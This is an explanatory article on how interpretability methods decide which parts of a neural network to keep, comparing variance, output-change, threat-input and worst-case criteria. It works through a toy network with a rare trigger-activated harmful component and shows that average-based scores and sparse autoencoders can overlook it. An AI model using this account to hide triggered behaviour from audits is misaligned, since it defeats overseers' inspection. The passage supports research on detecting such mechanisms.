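# Choosing which details of a neural network to keep: relevance criteria based on variance, output change, threat inputs and worst cases

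## What it means to call part of a network irrelevant

A relevance criterion is a rule for scoring the internal parts of a neural network to decide which ones to keep in a simplified description. The subject belongs mainly to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal workings produce its outputs. Some of its vocabulary comes from statistical physics, where the question of what a description can leave out is much older. The choice of criterion matters for safety because a network could contain a part that does nothing on nearly every input but causes serious harm on the rest. Some sensible criteria rank such a part highest, and others rank it lowest.

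### What a network contains, and why people simplify it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Training sets some of the numbers used in these operations, called weights, which then stay the same for every input. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the input. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token.

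Almost all current language models are transformers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the usual way of picturing one. At every token position the model carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream. Attention heads and MLP blocks read from this list and add their output back into it. The heads move information between token positions, while an MLP block works on each position separately and consists of thousands of neurons, each contributing a single activation. Because all outputs are added to the same list, an early block can affect any later one. The models in that study are small by present standards, with two to four billion weights, but they still have 234 to 1,188 heads and blocks and 229,376 to 350,208 neurons.

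Nobody can read a third of a million neurons, and reading them individually doesn't help much because most respond to a jumble of unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, grew out of this idea. It is a small second network trained to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active features out of a large learned set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and many of these directions match something a person can name. A simplified description can keep or drop neurons, directions, SAE features, attention heads or pieces of a weight matrix. Here, "component" means any of these.

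*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of successful simplification. The researchers, at OpenAI, trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then wrote twenty simple tasks and searched, for each, for the smallest set of components that could still do it with a loss of 0.15, which is roughly what a model scores when it gives the right completion a probability of 86 percent. For the task of closing a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, the set has 12 nodes (their finest-grained components) and 9 connections after some further pruning by hand. One neuron responds to either kind of quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end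 of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value forward, which determines the mark the model predicts.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim carries out one task. To test one, Gao and colleagues froze every node outside it at that node's average activation over the training data. This is a form of ablation, which removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its mean, or to its value on another input. The network could still perform the task, but it failed badly when they instead ablated the circuit's few nodes and left everything else alone.

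The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and closing strings requires 9 of them. The other 32 are irrelevant to that task, but the experiment gives no reason to think they are irrelevant to anything else.

### Relevance in physics

Physicists faced the same issue with magnets. A magnet contains an enormous number of atoms, each of which acts like a tiny magnet, called a spin. To predict the overall magnetization, physicists can group neighboring spins into blocks, replace each block with a single averaged spin, and adjust the interaction strengths so that the simpler description still gives the right large-scale measurements. They then repeat the process with the blocks. Grouping and averaging the spins is coarse-graining, adjusting the interactions is rescaling, and the whole procedure is renormalization. Physicists call a term in the description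 relevant if its effect on the large-scale measurements grows as the steps repeat, and irrelevant if its effect shrinks. The effect of a few terms, called marginal, neither grows nor shrinks at first, and only a finer calculation shows which it will eventually do.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying this way of thinking to neural networks, as the basis of a research program for bounding the effects of discarded detail. It does not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense used in physics. The definition of irrelevance transfers most easily. In this scheme, a coarse-graining starts from a set of features, a scale with a cutoff, and one or more observables, each with an error budget. An observable is any measurable quantity or behavior that the simplification should preserve, such as accuracy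 at predicting the next token or the reading of a probe for some unsafe behavior. Its error budget is the largest acceptable change in it. A claim that a component is irrelevant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the observables and their error budgets.

Scale is the least familiar of these ingredients. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of a small SAE with one feature for scientists, which splits in a larger SAE into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. The difference between Einstein and Turing matters for identifying which scientist a text is about, but not for telling whether it is about a scientist. Li and Subramani found an effect of scale in real models when they ablated circuits for six tasks, including addition and simple logic. When the units were whole heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit hurt its accuracy only slightly more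 than ablating another task's circuit. The gap was 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under another. When the units were single neurons, ablating a task's own circuit did far more damage than ablating another's. So whether a model has parts specifically for addition depends partly on the size of the units.

In a magnet, physical distance provides the scale. A network has no such built-in scale, and Greenspan and colleagues concede that finding one is largely an empirical matter. One candidate is variance, the average squared distance of an activation from its mean. In *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025), Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel coarse-grain a network by removing the directions in which its outputs and internal signals vary least over the data, and add a rescaling step so that they can sort perturbations into relevant and irrelevant ones. Low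 variance here corresponds to short distance in the magnet. This seems a reasonable way to set up a theory, but using variance to test importance assumes that what varies little matters little, which can fail quite easily.

The most worrying failure involves what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant term. Such a term shrinks under coarse-graining like any other irrelevant term, but setting it to zero changes the large-scale behavior. Greenspan and colleagues list such features among the ways their own program could go wrong. They conclude that one must choose the observables well, but this advice only helps someone who already knows which behavior to watch.

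### Four questions that every criterion answers

Turning the definition into a number for each component takes some further decisions, and they come down to four. What replaces the component when it goes? What difference does one then measure? On which inputs? And how does one combine the differences on many inputs into a single score? In symbols, for a component c,

score(c) = combine over inputs x in D of d( M(x), M(x with c set to r) )

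where M(x) is whatever one measures on the network for input x, r is the replacement, d is the measure of difference, D is the set of inputs, and "combine" stands for a mean, a percentile or a maximum. Even plain variance fits the pattern. It is the mean, over ordinary data, of the squared change in the activation itself when the component's average replaces its value.

The value used to replace a component's output can greatly change how important the component appears. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can damage a network's performance. It deletes the information the component carried about the input, which is the effect one wants to measure. It can also introduce false information, which they call spoofing, so that later layers treat the input as a different one or receive a combination of signals that never arose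 in training. To limit spoofing, they find the constant value that does the least damage on average and compare the resulting loss with the loss from the usual replacements. They tested this in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". For the median component, the loss under the best constant was 11.1 percent of the loss under zero, 33.0 percent of the loss under the mean, and 17.7 percent of the loss under a value from another random input. All of these replacements remove the component's information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute all of the extra loss to spoofing. If they are right, replacing a component's output with zero makes the typical component in this model look about nine times as important as it is.

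The choice of replacement value can also determine whether a part counts as irrelevant. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so the correct circuit is in principle known. At each position, the transformer computes what share of the characters so far are the letter x. The only usable information that one of its connections carries is the position. Setting that connection to zero removes this information, so the connection belongs in the circuit. Replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing, because the position information is the same for every input, so the connection is irrelevant by this test. Both results are valid answers to different questions, and the researcher has to decide whether keeping track of position is part of the task.

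One can measure the difference in the activations, by how badly the simplified description reconstructs them, or in the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares the next-token probabilities of the circuit and the full model using the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Li and Subramani count how many answers go wrong. These two output measures can disagree. If removing a component lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.55, the KL divergence registers the change, but accuracy stays the same because that answer is still the most likely one.

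The inputs usually come from one narrow task, because people define circuits in terms of such tasks. An analysis can also use two sets of inputs without anyone pointing it out. Gao and colleagues, for example, measured the loss on their twenty tasks but took their replacement values from all of the training data.

That leaves the combining, for which nearly everyone takes an average. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives a typical formula. Let m be a measure of performance, C the circuit with everything else set to its mean, M the full model, and ∅ the model with every component set to its mean. Then

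faithfulness = average of [m(C, x) − m(∅, x)] ÷ average of [m(M, x) − m(∅, x)]

and a score of 1 means that the circuit does on average as well as the model. Miller and colleagues checked what such an average can hide, using a much-studied circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences. Its discoverers had reported that it recovered 87 percent of the full model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. Computing the percentage for each sentence first and averaging afterwards gave a substantially higher figure. On single sentences the scores ranged widely, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so the respectable average came partly from large errors in opposite directions. They advise researchers to look at the worst case as well as the average.

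People who agree on all four answers may still get different lists of components. Li and Subramani compared two fast methods for estimating the effect of replacing a component's value with its value on an altered input. Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. With heads and blocks as the units, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23 percent of the components that appeared in either, while one method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56 percent.

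### Three coordinates scored four ways

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how the answers interact. It has three activation coordinates, and its output is

output = 0.01 × a₁ + 1 × a₂ + 1 × a₃

The first coordinate, a₁, varies around zero with a standard deviation of 10, but its weight in the output is only 0.01. The second, a₂, varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 and has weight 1. Clipping keeps both within four standard deviations of zero, so |a₁| never exceeds 40 and |a₂| never exceeds 4. The third is zero on all but one in a million inputs. On that input, the trigger, it equals 10 and raises the output by 10, which causes the harm. Ablating a coordinate means setting it to zero.

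The variances are 10² = 100 for the first coordinate, 1 for the second, and 10² × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0001 for the third. The mean squared change in the output is the variance times the square of the weight, which is 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 for the first coordinate and the same as the variance for the other two. If a tenth of a set of threat inputs, chosen to resemble situations in which harm is feared, contain the trigger, the mean squared change for the third coordinate rises to 10² × 0.1 = 10 on that set, while the values for the first two stay the same. The largest change in the output that each coordinate can cause is 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 for the first, 4 for the second, and 10 for the third.

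| Coordinate | Variance | Mean squared output change, ordinary inputs | Mean squared output change, threat inputs | Largest output change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (large, almost unused) | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| Second (ordinary) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Third (rare, harmful) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 10 | 10 |
| Order, highest score first | 1st, 2nd, 3rd | 2nd, 1st, 3rd | 3rd, 2nd, 1st | 3rd, 2nd, 1st |

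The last column is in units of output and the others are in squared units, so scores can only be compared within a column. If the simplified description has room for one coordinate, the variance criterion keeps the first, which barely affects the output. Measuring output change corrects that error and keeps the second. The third coordinate scores only 0.0001 on both criteria, so with room for two, both keep the first and second and drop the third, which does the harm. The threat-input and maximum criteria both keep the third and drop the first instead. Dropping the first changes the output by at most 0.4.

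Which coordinates can be removed also depends on the error budget. Suppose the observable is the mean squared output change on ordinary inputs. With a budget of 0.05, the first and third coordinates can both be removed, since together they contribute an error of 0.0101 if they vary independently. With a budget of 0.001, only the third can be removed. If the observable is instead the largest output change and the budget is 0.5, only the first can be removed, and the harmful third coordinate, which was the safest to remove under mean squared change, becomes the last one to remove.

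Two of the four questions have received little attention so far: what replaces a removed part, and how to combine its effects across inputs. Replacing a coordinate with its value on another random input, instead of with zero, doubles every mean squared score on ordinary inputs and so leaves their order unchanged. This result depends on the network only adding its parts together. In a real network the parts interact, and *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that when a circuit is ablated, components elsewhere may compensate, so the intact model may not need a circuit that can do the task alone. When combining effects across inputs, a percentile can miss a rare effect, even though it seems a sensible compromise between a mean and a maximum. The 99.9th percentile of the output change from the third coordinate is exactly zero, because that coordinate is zero on 99.9999 percent of inputs. A maximum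 taken over a sample can miss the effect too. Ten thousand random inputs have about a one percent chance of including the trigger, and without it the largest recorded change for the third coordinate is also zero.

The threat column depends just as heavily on the trigger being present in the threat inputs. A share much smaller than a tenth would be enough. The third coordinate overtakes the first once more than one threat input in ten thousand contains the trigger, and it overtakes the second at one in a hundred. But if the people who assembled the threat inputs guessed wrong about what sets off the harm, and none of their inputs contains the trigger, the third coordinate is zero on all of them. Its score is then exactly zero, which is lower than the 0.0001 it gets on ordinary data.

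## Choosing what to measure: error in the activations or change in the output

In the three-coordinate example, moving the measurement from the activations to the output reversed the order of the first two coordinates. Anyone who simplifies a real network must also choose where to measure. Researchers usually train SAEs to reduce error in the activations but judge them largely by the change in the output, so it matters how well the two measures agree.

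### Keeping what varies most

The plainest version of the variance criterion is principal component analysis, or PCA. One records the activation vector a at some point in the network for many inputs, computes its mean μ, and forms the covariance matrix

C = mean over inputs of (a − μ)(a − μ)ᵀ

The eigenvectors of C, written v₁, v₂ and so on, are perpendicular directions in activation space. The eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the activations along vᵢ, and by convention λ₁ is the largest. A simplified description keeps the first k directions and holds the activation at its mean along all the others:

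â = μ + sum over i ≤ k of [vᵢᵀ(a − μ)] vᵢ

The reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. Here it equals the sum of the dropped eigenvalues, and no other choice of k directions makes it smaller. People usually report it as a share:

variance explained = 1 − (mean of ‖a − â‖²) ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)

Researchers call an SAE's learned set of directions its dictionary. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, write the standard version as

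f = ReLU(Wₑa + bₑ)

â = Dᵀf + b

loss = ‖a − â‖² + φ × (sum of the entries of f)

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, each row of D is that feature's direction, and the penalty φ pushes most entries of f to zero. In TopK, a common variant, the SAE keeps only the k largest entries on each input and needs no penalty. Both versions use the same squared-error term that PCA minimizes. An error of a given size adds the same amount to this term in every direction, whether later layers amplify that direction or discard it.

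Training on this loss takes less compute. A researcher can run the language model once over a large body of text, store the activations, and train many SAEs on them. Training on the output instead requires running both the original and the modified network on every batch, then working backward through the layers to find out how the SAE should change. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) calculates the difference for six SAEs in the middle of a model. The extra passes multiply the compute for producing activations by four, running the second half of the network doubles it, and being unable to share activations among the SAEs multiplies it by six, for a total of up to 48 times as much.

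The other advantage of the variance criterion is that it doesn't require choosing which behaviors to measure. An output measure covers only the outputs somebody chose, whereas the activations hold whatever later layers might use, including for behaviors nobody has thought to test. If the reconstruction error were exactly zero, the rest of the network would compute exactly what it did before, so every observable would be unchanged. This is probably the best argument for the variance criterion for someone who fears a harmful behavior but can't say what it looks like. In practice, however, the error is never zero, and the effect of a small error depends on how strongly the later layers respond to it.

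### Evidence that variance and function come apart

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built a case where they knew in advance how important each feature should be. They trained small networks to output two unrelated properties of lists of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The networks learned to output both perfectly on new lists, so both properties mattered equally to the output. *Representation biases*, a later paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy property nevertheless accounted for over 50 percent of the variance in the last layer before the output, and the hard one for only around 5 percent.

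With its activations simplified to the top two principal components, the network still got the easy property right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one, which needed at least four components. Lampinen and colleagues also checked that the network used the low-variance direction. Pushing the activations along it flipped the network's answers about the hard property, but changed its answers about the easy one only if the push was extremely large. The push could also be smaller than the one needed to flip the easy answers.

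They traced the gap partly to the order of learning, since networks learn easy properties first, and partly to the fact that a network can compute a complicated property in several different ways. Teaching the hard property first narrowed the gap. A property present in 10 percent of training examples also took up less variance than an equally difficult one present in half of them, even though the networks learned both. Some of this effect of rarity follows from arithmetic. A feature that shifts the activation by a distance m on a fraction r of inputs contributes a variance of m²r(1 − r), which is 0.25m² at one half, 0.09m² at one tenth, and about 0.000001m² at one in a million. To match the variance of a feature present half the time, the one-in-a-million feature would need a shift 500 times as large.

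These were small networks on artificial tasks, and the bias didn't always favor the easier feature. In one type of image network, shape took up more variance than color, although color was easier to learn. If anything, this inconsistency makes the variance criterion worse, because simply giving extra weight to difficult features won't fix it. Lampinen and colleagues expect SAEs to share the bias because SAEs are trained on squared error. Their experiments don't test this, but the reasoning seems sound.

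In large transformers, a few activation values can be so much larger than the rest that a reconstruction scores almost perfectly on total variance explained while missing much of the remaining variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these values can put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along the first principal component. They report that an SAE can explain 99.96 percent of the total variance and still miss 33 percent of the variance outside that component. If the variance outside it is only 0.1 percent of the total, missing a third of it lowers the score by about 0.03 percentage points.

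Small components of the weights can also matter to the output. A weight matrix stretches each of a set of perpendicular input directions by some factor, called a singular value, and the directions with the smallest factors seem the natural ones to discard. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) sorted the singular values of each matrix into tenths by size, set one tenth at a time to zero, and measured how much worse the model predicted text. As expected, removing the largest tenth made predictions much worse for every type of matrix. But in two types of matrix in Pythia, a family of open models for research, removing the smallest tenth worsened predictions more than removing tenths from the middle.

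Fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task, made the smallest singular values far more important. Staats and colleagues trained BERT, an older text model from Google, to answer yes-or-no questions about short passages. Removing the smallest tenth of the values before this training hardly changed the final accuracy, but removing them afterward reduced it sharply. They suggest that safety training may also rely on small singular values, so compressing a finished model could erase the effects of that training. This is a guess, since they didn't test a model with safety training, but it's worth checking because companies usually compress models after safety training.

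The most direct comparison holds the squared error fixed and varies the error's direction. One replaces an activation either with its SAE reconstruction or with a random point at the same distance from the original, and compares the effects on the output. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, ran this test on about two million tokens and confirmed an earlier finding that the SAE reconstruction changes the predictions much more. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, report that in earlier work the SAE reconstruction increased the model's loss several times as much as the random point did, by a factor that varied by layer.

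Lee and Heimersheim give a simpler explanation for this than a defect peculiar to SAEs, which is what it first looked like. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, while a random error spreads evenly over all of them and so mostly falls in directions that barely affect the output. They therefore generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference within each pair as the direction of the random error. Compared with this baseline, the SAE errors looked mostly ordinary, although the match was poor in some layers.

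Their result means that directions with high variance tend to be the ones that affect the output, so variance is a reasonable first guess for a typical direction. But two errors of the same size can still change the output by very different amounts, and reconstruction error doesn't measure that difference. SAE errors are also far from random noise, because SAEs leave out much of the same information each time. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector, and that larger SAEs have high error on mostly the same passages as smaller ones.

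### Measuring at the output

The alternative is to remove a component, or replace the activations with their reconstruction, and then run the rest of the network. Let p be the original network's probabilities for the next token and q the probabilities after the change. Two measures are common:

loss increase = mean of [log p(actual next token) − log q(actual next token)]

KL divergence = sum over tokens y of p(y) × log[p(y) ÷ q(y)]

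The loss increase and the KL divergence are both measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The loss increase depends only on the probability of the token that came next in the text, and it is negative when the change improves that prediction. The KL divergence compares all the probabilities, so it also detects shifts in probability among the wrong tokens, and it is zero only when p and q are identical.

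Both measures correct the error that ranking by variance caused in the toy example, but they have their own problems. Delisle and Tan found that massive activations distort importance rankings based on ablation damage as well as those based on variance. SAE features can reconstruct the dominant direction in many ways, and each training run produces a different set of features for it, which then fill the top of the ranking. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. When they removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterward, the share of top features common to two runs rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent in the affected models.

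### When a low-variance direction matters

For small changes, a standard approximation shows how variance and output change are related. Suppose that removing a component moves the activation from a to a + d, and write p(y|a) for the probability of output y. The KL divergence is

KL = − sum over y of p(y|a) × [log p(y|a + d) − log p(y|a)]

A Taylor expansion replaces the logarithm at the new point with its value, slope and curvature at the old one:

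log p(y|a + d) ≈ log p(y|a) + dᵀ∇log p(y|a) + ½ dᵀ∇²log p(y|a) d

Putting this into the formula for KL cancels the first term on the right. The slope term also disappears when one averages it over y, because the probabilities must always add up to 1 and any gain for one output is a loss for others. Only the curvature term remains:

KL ≈ ½ dᵀF d, where F = − sum over y of p(y|a) ∇²log p(y|a)

F is the Fisher information of the output with respect to the activations. *Information-Geometric Forward Policy Training in GFlowNets* (2026) goes through the same steps for a change in a model's parameters, and the algebra is identical for activations.

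Zaher and colleagues give the form that F takes in a transformer. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token and then converts the logits into probabilities. If J is the matrix of slopes of the logits with respect to the activations, then

F = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

where diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities along its diagonal. Multiplying this out gives a simple reading of the approximation. The change d shifts the logits by Jd, and dᵀFd is the variance of those shifts across tokens, with each token weighted by its probability. The KL divergence is about half that variance. Raising every logit by the same amount therefore costs nothing, and neither does a change d that J maps to zero. Zaher and colleagues point out that SAEs trained on squared error still spend effort on reproducing such invisible changes, although their own experiments don't compute F.

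Now take a single direction v of length 1, and let t be how far the activation lies from its mean along v. Setting the activation to its mean along v gives d = −tv, so

average KL ≈ ½ × mean over inputs of [t² × vᵀFv]

The mean of t² is the variance that PCA uses. The other factor, vᵀFv, is how sensitive the output is to that direction. If sensitivity doesn't depend on t, the score is half the variance times the average sensitivity, so a direction with a ten-thousandth of another's variance matters just as much if the output is ten thousand times more sensitive to it. A low-variance direction can also matter when the few inputs with large t are the ones on which the output is sensitive to it.

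*Concept frustration* (2026) derives a closed form for a network with a yes-or-no output, F = p(1 − p)ggᵀ, where p is the probability of "yes" and g is the slope of the log-odds with respect to the activations. Suppose that p is 0.5, and that one direction has a variance of 100 and a slope of 0.01, while another has a variance of 0.01 and a slope of 4. Removing the first changes the output by about ½ × 100 × 0.25 × 0.0001 = 0.00125 nats. Removing the second changes it by about ½ × 0.01 × 0.25 × 16 = 0.02 nats, which is 16 times as much. PCA would still keep the first and drop the second.

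Researchers already rank directions this way in other fields. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) describes a version for a network trained on particle physics data. The method averages JᵀJ over 8,000 events, where J now holds the slopes of the network's predictions, and takes the eigenvectors of the result. This is the same procedure as PCA with a different matrix. The average measures only sensitivity, so the method accounts for the size of the actual variation separately, by using activations already rescaled to a standard spread.

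The approximation is accurate only for small changes, and removing a component is often a large one. It fails badly when the network is confident. For example, a component might suppress a harmful answer, holding its probability p at one in a million. If removing the component raises the log-odds by 13.8, the probability rises to one half. The true KL divergence is 0.69 nats, but the approximation gives ½ × 0.000001 × 13.8², or about 0.0001 nats, because p(1 − p) is tiny before the removal. The approximation therefore underestimates the component's importance by a factor of about 7,000.

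Experiments on GPT-2 small also give reason for caution about the Fisher approximation. Lee and Heimersheim moved activations increasingly far along various directions and plotted the average KL divergence. Typically the curve stayed nearly flat at first and then rose roughly linearly. A parabola also starts flat but doesn't straighten out, so the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the KL divergence further along. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) finds such plateaus around activations that the model itself produced, but not around artificial ones built from SAE features. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025), on storing weights at lower precision, notes that the small-change assumption is harder to defend when the precision is very low. The Fisher approximation is good for understanding why variance misleads and for screening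 many directions quickly, but claiming that a removal is safe still requires carrying it out and running the network.

### Training on the output directly

If output change is what matters, one can train the SAE on it from the beginning. Braun and colleagues tried this in 2024 on GPT-2 small, keeping the model's own weights fixed, and compared three losses. The local loss is the standard squared error at the layer where the SAE sits. The end-to-end loss drops that term and uses the KL divergence at the output. The end-to-end loss with downstream reconstruction adds the squared error at all later layers. All three include the sparsity penalty. For a close comparison they picked one SAE of each kind with a similar effect on the model's loss:

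| Training loss | Active features per token | Features in use overall | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with downstream reconstruction | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAE matched the local one's performance with 40 percent as many active features, and across a range of sparsity levels both end-to-end methods needed fewer than half as many. Braun and colleagues conclude that local SAEs use much of their capacity on detail that the network hardly uses. The end-to-end runs took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but giving the local method a larger dictionary or twice as much data didn't noticeably narrow the gap.

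The plain end-to-end SAE produced the right output, but the activations in the layers between the SAE and the output were much further from the originals than with the local SAE. The modified network may have been reaching the same predictions through different computations, which would make it a poor guide to how the original network works. The end-to-end SAE's features also varied between training runs. Adding the downstream term brought the later activations nearly as close to the originals as the local SAE did, and kept most of the savings. So the best of the three methods measures error in both the activations and the output, and measuring the output alone would not have revealed the problem.

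Lee and Heimersheim later tested whether end-to-end features influence the output more than local ones, as they should if they're more important. They pushed activations along individual features and found that, at similar levels of sparsity, the end-to-end features had no more effect than the local ones. The plain end-to-end features had the least. They found this surprising and suspect that the end-to-end features point in more evenly spread directions. They also note that equal sparsity may not be a fair basis for comparison. The savings that Braun and colleagues measured still stand, but the result weakens the idea that training on the output picks out the features that affect it most.

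Karvonen's 2025 study achieved most of the improvement with much less compute. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added the KL divergence to the loss only for the last 25 million tokens, which is between 0.5 and 10 percent of a typical training run. He rescaled the KL term on every batch to keep it as large as the squared error. This closed 20 to 50 percent of the gap in loss between the original model and the model with the SAE inserted. On Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, his method matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels and took about half the time. It did worse at the strictest level, with 20 active features per token.

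Several other quick fixes gave similar gains, and combining them added little. One of them, *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), adjusts the language model to suit the SAE. This reduces the gap, but the SAE then describes a slightly different model from the original. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAEs share one easily corrected source of error. If so, training on squared error produces mostly useful features but gets some details wrong in ways that affect the output. But a smaller change in the output doesn't guarantee a better set of features. On a set of broader tests, his fine-tuned SAEs improved in some respects and got worse in others. For one SAE design, fine-tuning made it easier to find a single feature for a given concept, but made the SAE less effective for removing a misleading association from a classifier.

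### The same score from different features

A relevance criterion can't be used to choose which components to keep if it gives two quite different sets of components the same score. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues show how easily this happens. They trained four designs of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. By the usual output measure, the SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens were generally very close to the reference, and even those trained on 5 million were only a little behind.

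Ghosh and colleagues also paired each feature with its closest counterpart in the reference SAE and counted only strong matches. For one SAE design on Gemma 2, 2 percent of the features matched after 5 million tokens and 29 percent after 50 million. Stopping training when the output measure leveled off would have produced an SAE that preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference but shared fewer than a third of its features.

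Reconstruction error can also level off early. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* follows SAEs trained on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but the similarity between separate runs kept rising for more than a thousand passes. In *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, reconstruction could appear to have converged while features from different runs were hardly more alike than random ones.

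Earlier work cited by Ghosh and colleagues suggests a less worrying reading of these results. In that work, the unstable features carried little information and fell into groups that together covered the same directions in every run. If so, the runs keep the same part of the activation space and differ only in how they divide it up. The massive activations fit this explanation, since every run rebuilds the same dominant direction out of different pieces. But the division still matters to anyone who wants to inspect features individually. If someone looks through the top 50 features in one SAE and finds nothing alarming, a second SAE with the same score may divide the same activations into 50 others that they have never seen.

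### What an average hides

Everything so far has used averages over inputs, and for rare behavior the average matters more than the choice between activations and outputs. Suppose that dropping a component changes the output by 10 nats on one input in a million and changes nothing otherwise. A change that large means, for example, that a token the original network considered nearly certain now has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The component's contribution to the mean is

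10 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.00001 nats

The three SAEs in the table above raised the loss of GPT-2 small by 0.125 to 0.145 nats, which was ordinary for SAEs of that time. These increases are 12,500 to 14,500 times as large as the rare failure's contribution. Karvonen's fine-tuning cut the increase in loss by at most half, and half of the smallest increase here would still be over 6,000 times as large as that contribution. A failure of 10 nats would have to happen on one input in 80 to account for the whole 0.125 nats.

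Reporting the loss as a share makes the difficulty worse. GPT-2 small has an average loss of 3.139 nats on the text Braun and colleagues used, and guessing evenly among its 50,257 tokens would give 10.8. On a scale between those two losses, an SAE with a gap of 0.145 recovers 98 percent of the model's performance. Adding the rare failure would lower that score by about 0.0001 percentage points.

More data doesn't help much if we look only at the mean. If the change in loss typically varies by about 1 nat from token to token, chance alone shifts the average over two million tokens by about 0.0007 nats, or 70 times the effect. Those tokens would contain about two instances of the failure, which would probably be clear in a list of the individual changes. Lee and Heimersheim, who also averaged over two million tokens, acknowledge that relying on the mean may oversimplify what they measured.

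Training on the output doesn't remove the problem, because the training loss is an average too. The main obstacle for a rare feature is the limited size of the dictionary rather than the sparsity penalty, since a feature that is active only on the trigger incurs the penalty only there. A feature that improved the prediction by a tenth of a nat on one token in a thousand would reduce the average loss ten times as much as one that prevented the 10-nat failure, so training would strongly favor it for the same place in the dictionary.

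A rare feature that does get a place may still be counted as dead. Braun and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not been active in 500,000 tokens. A feature that works perfectly but responds to only one token in a million has about a 61 percent chance of being inactive for that long.

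## Choosing the inputs: ordinary data, a task or a threat distribution

The choice of inputs can matter more than any other part of a relevance criterion. A failure that happens on one input in a million barely changes an average over ordinary text, but it would dominate an average over inputs chosen to cause it. Ordinary data, such as web pages or chat logs, resembles what the network normally processes. A task set contains many versions of one problem, such as the Python exercises Gao and colleagues used to find their circuits. It is useful for explaining a single ability, but every detail that ability doesn't use gets a score near zero. A threat distribution consists of inputs chosen to resemble the situations in which someone fears harm.

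### What web text leaves out of an SAE

An experiment from 2024 shows that the choice of data can matter a great deal even when the usual scores hardly register it. Researchers trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. Both had 32,768 features, learned from 400 million tokens and used the same settings. One learned from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other from a million conversations with chatbots. The researchers then tested each SAE on both kinds of text:

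| SAE trained on | Tested on | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Loss increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | Chats | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.390 |
| Web text | Chats | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.502 |
| Chats | Web text | 74.2% | 93.7% | 0.616 |
| Web text | Web text | 80.8% | 97.1% | 0.280 |

On chats, the web-trained SAE recovered only about one percentage point less of the loss. Someone who saw only that column might reasonably use either SAE. The researchers then checked one direction that matters for safety, the refusal direction:

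r = mean of a over harmful requests − mean of a over harmless requests

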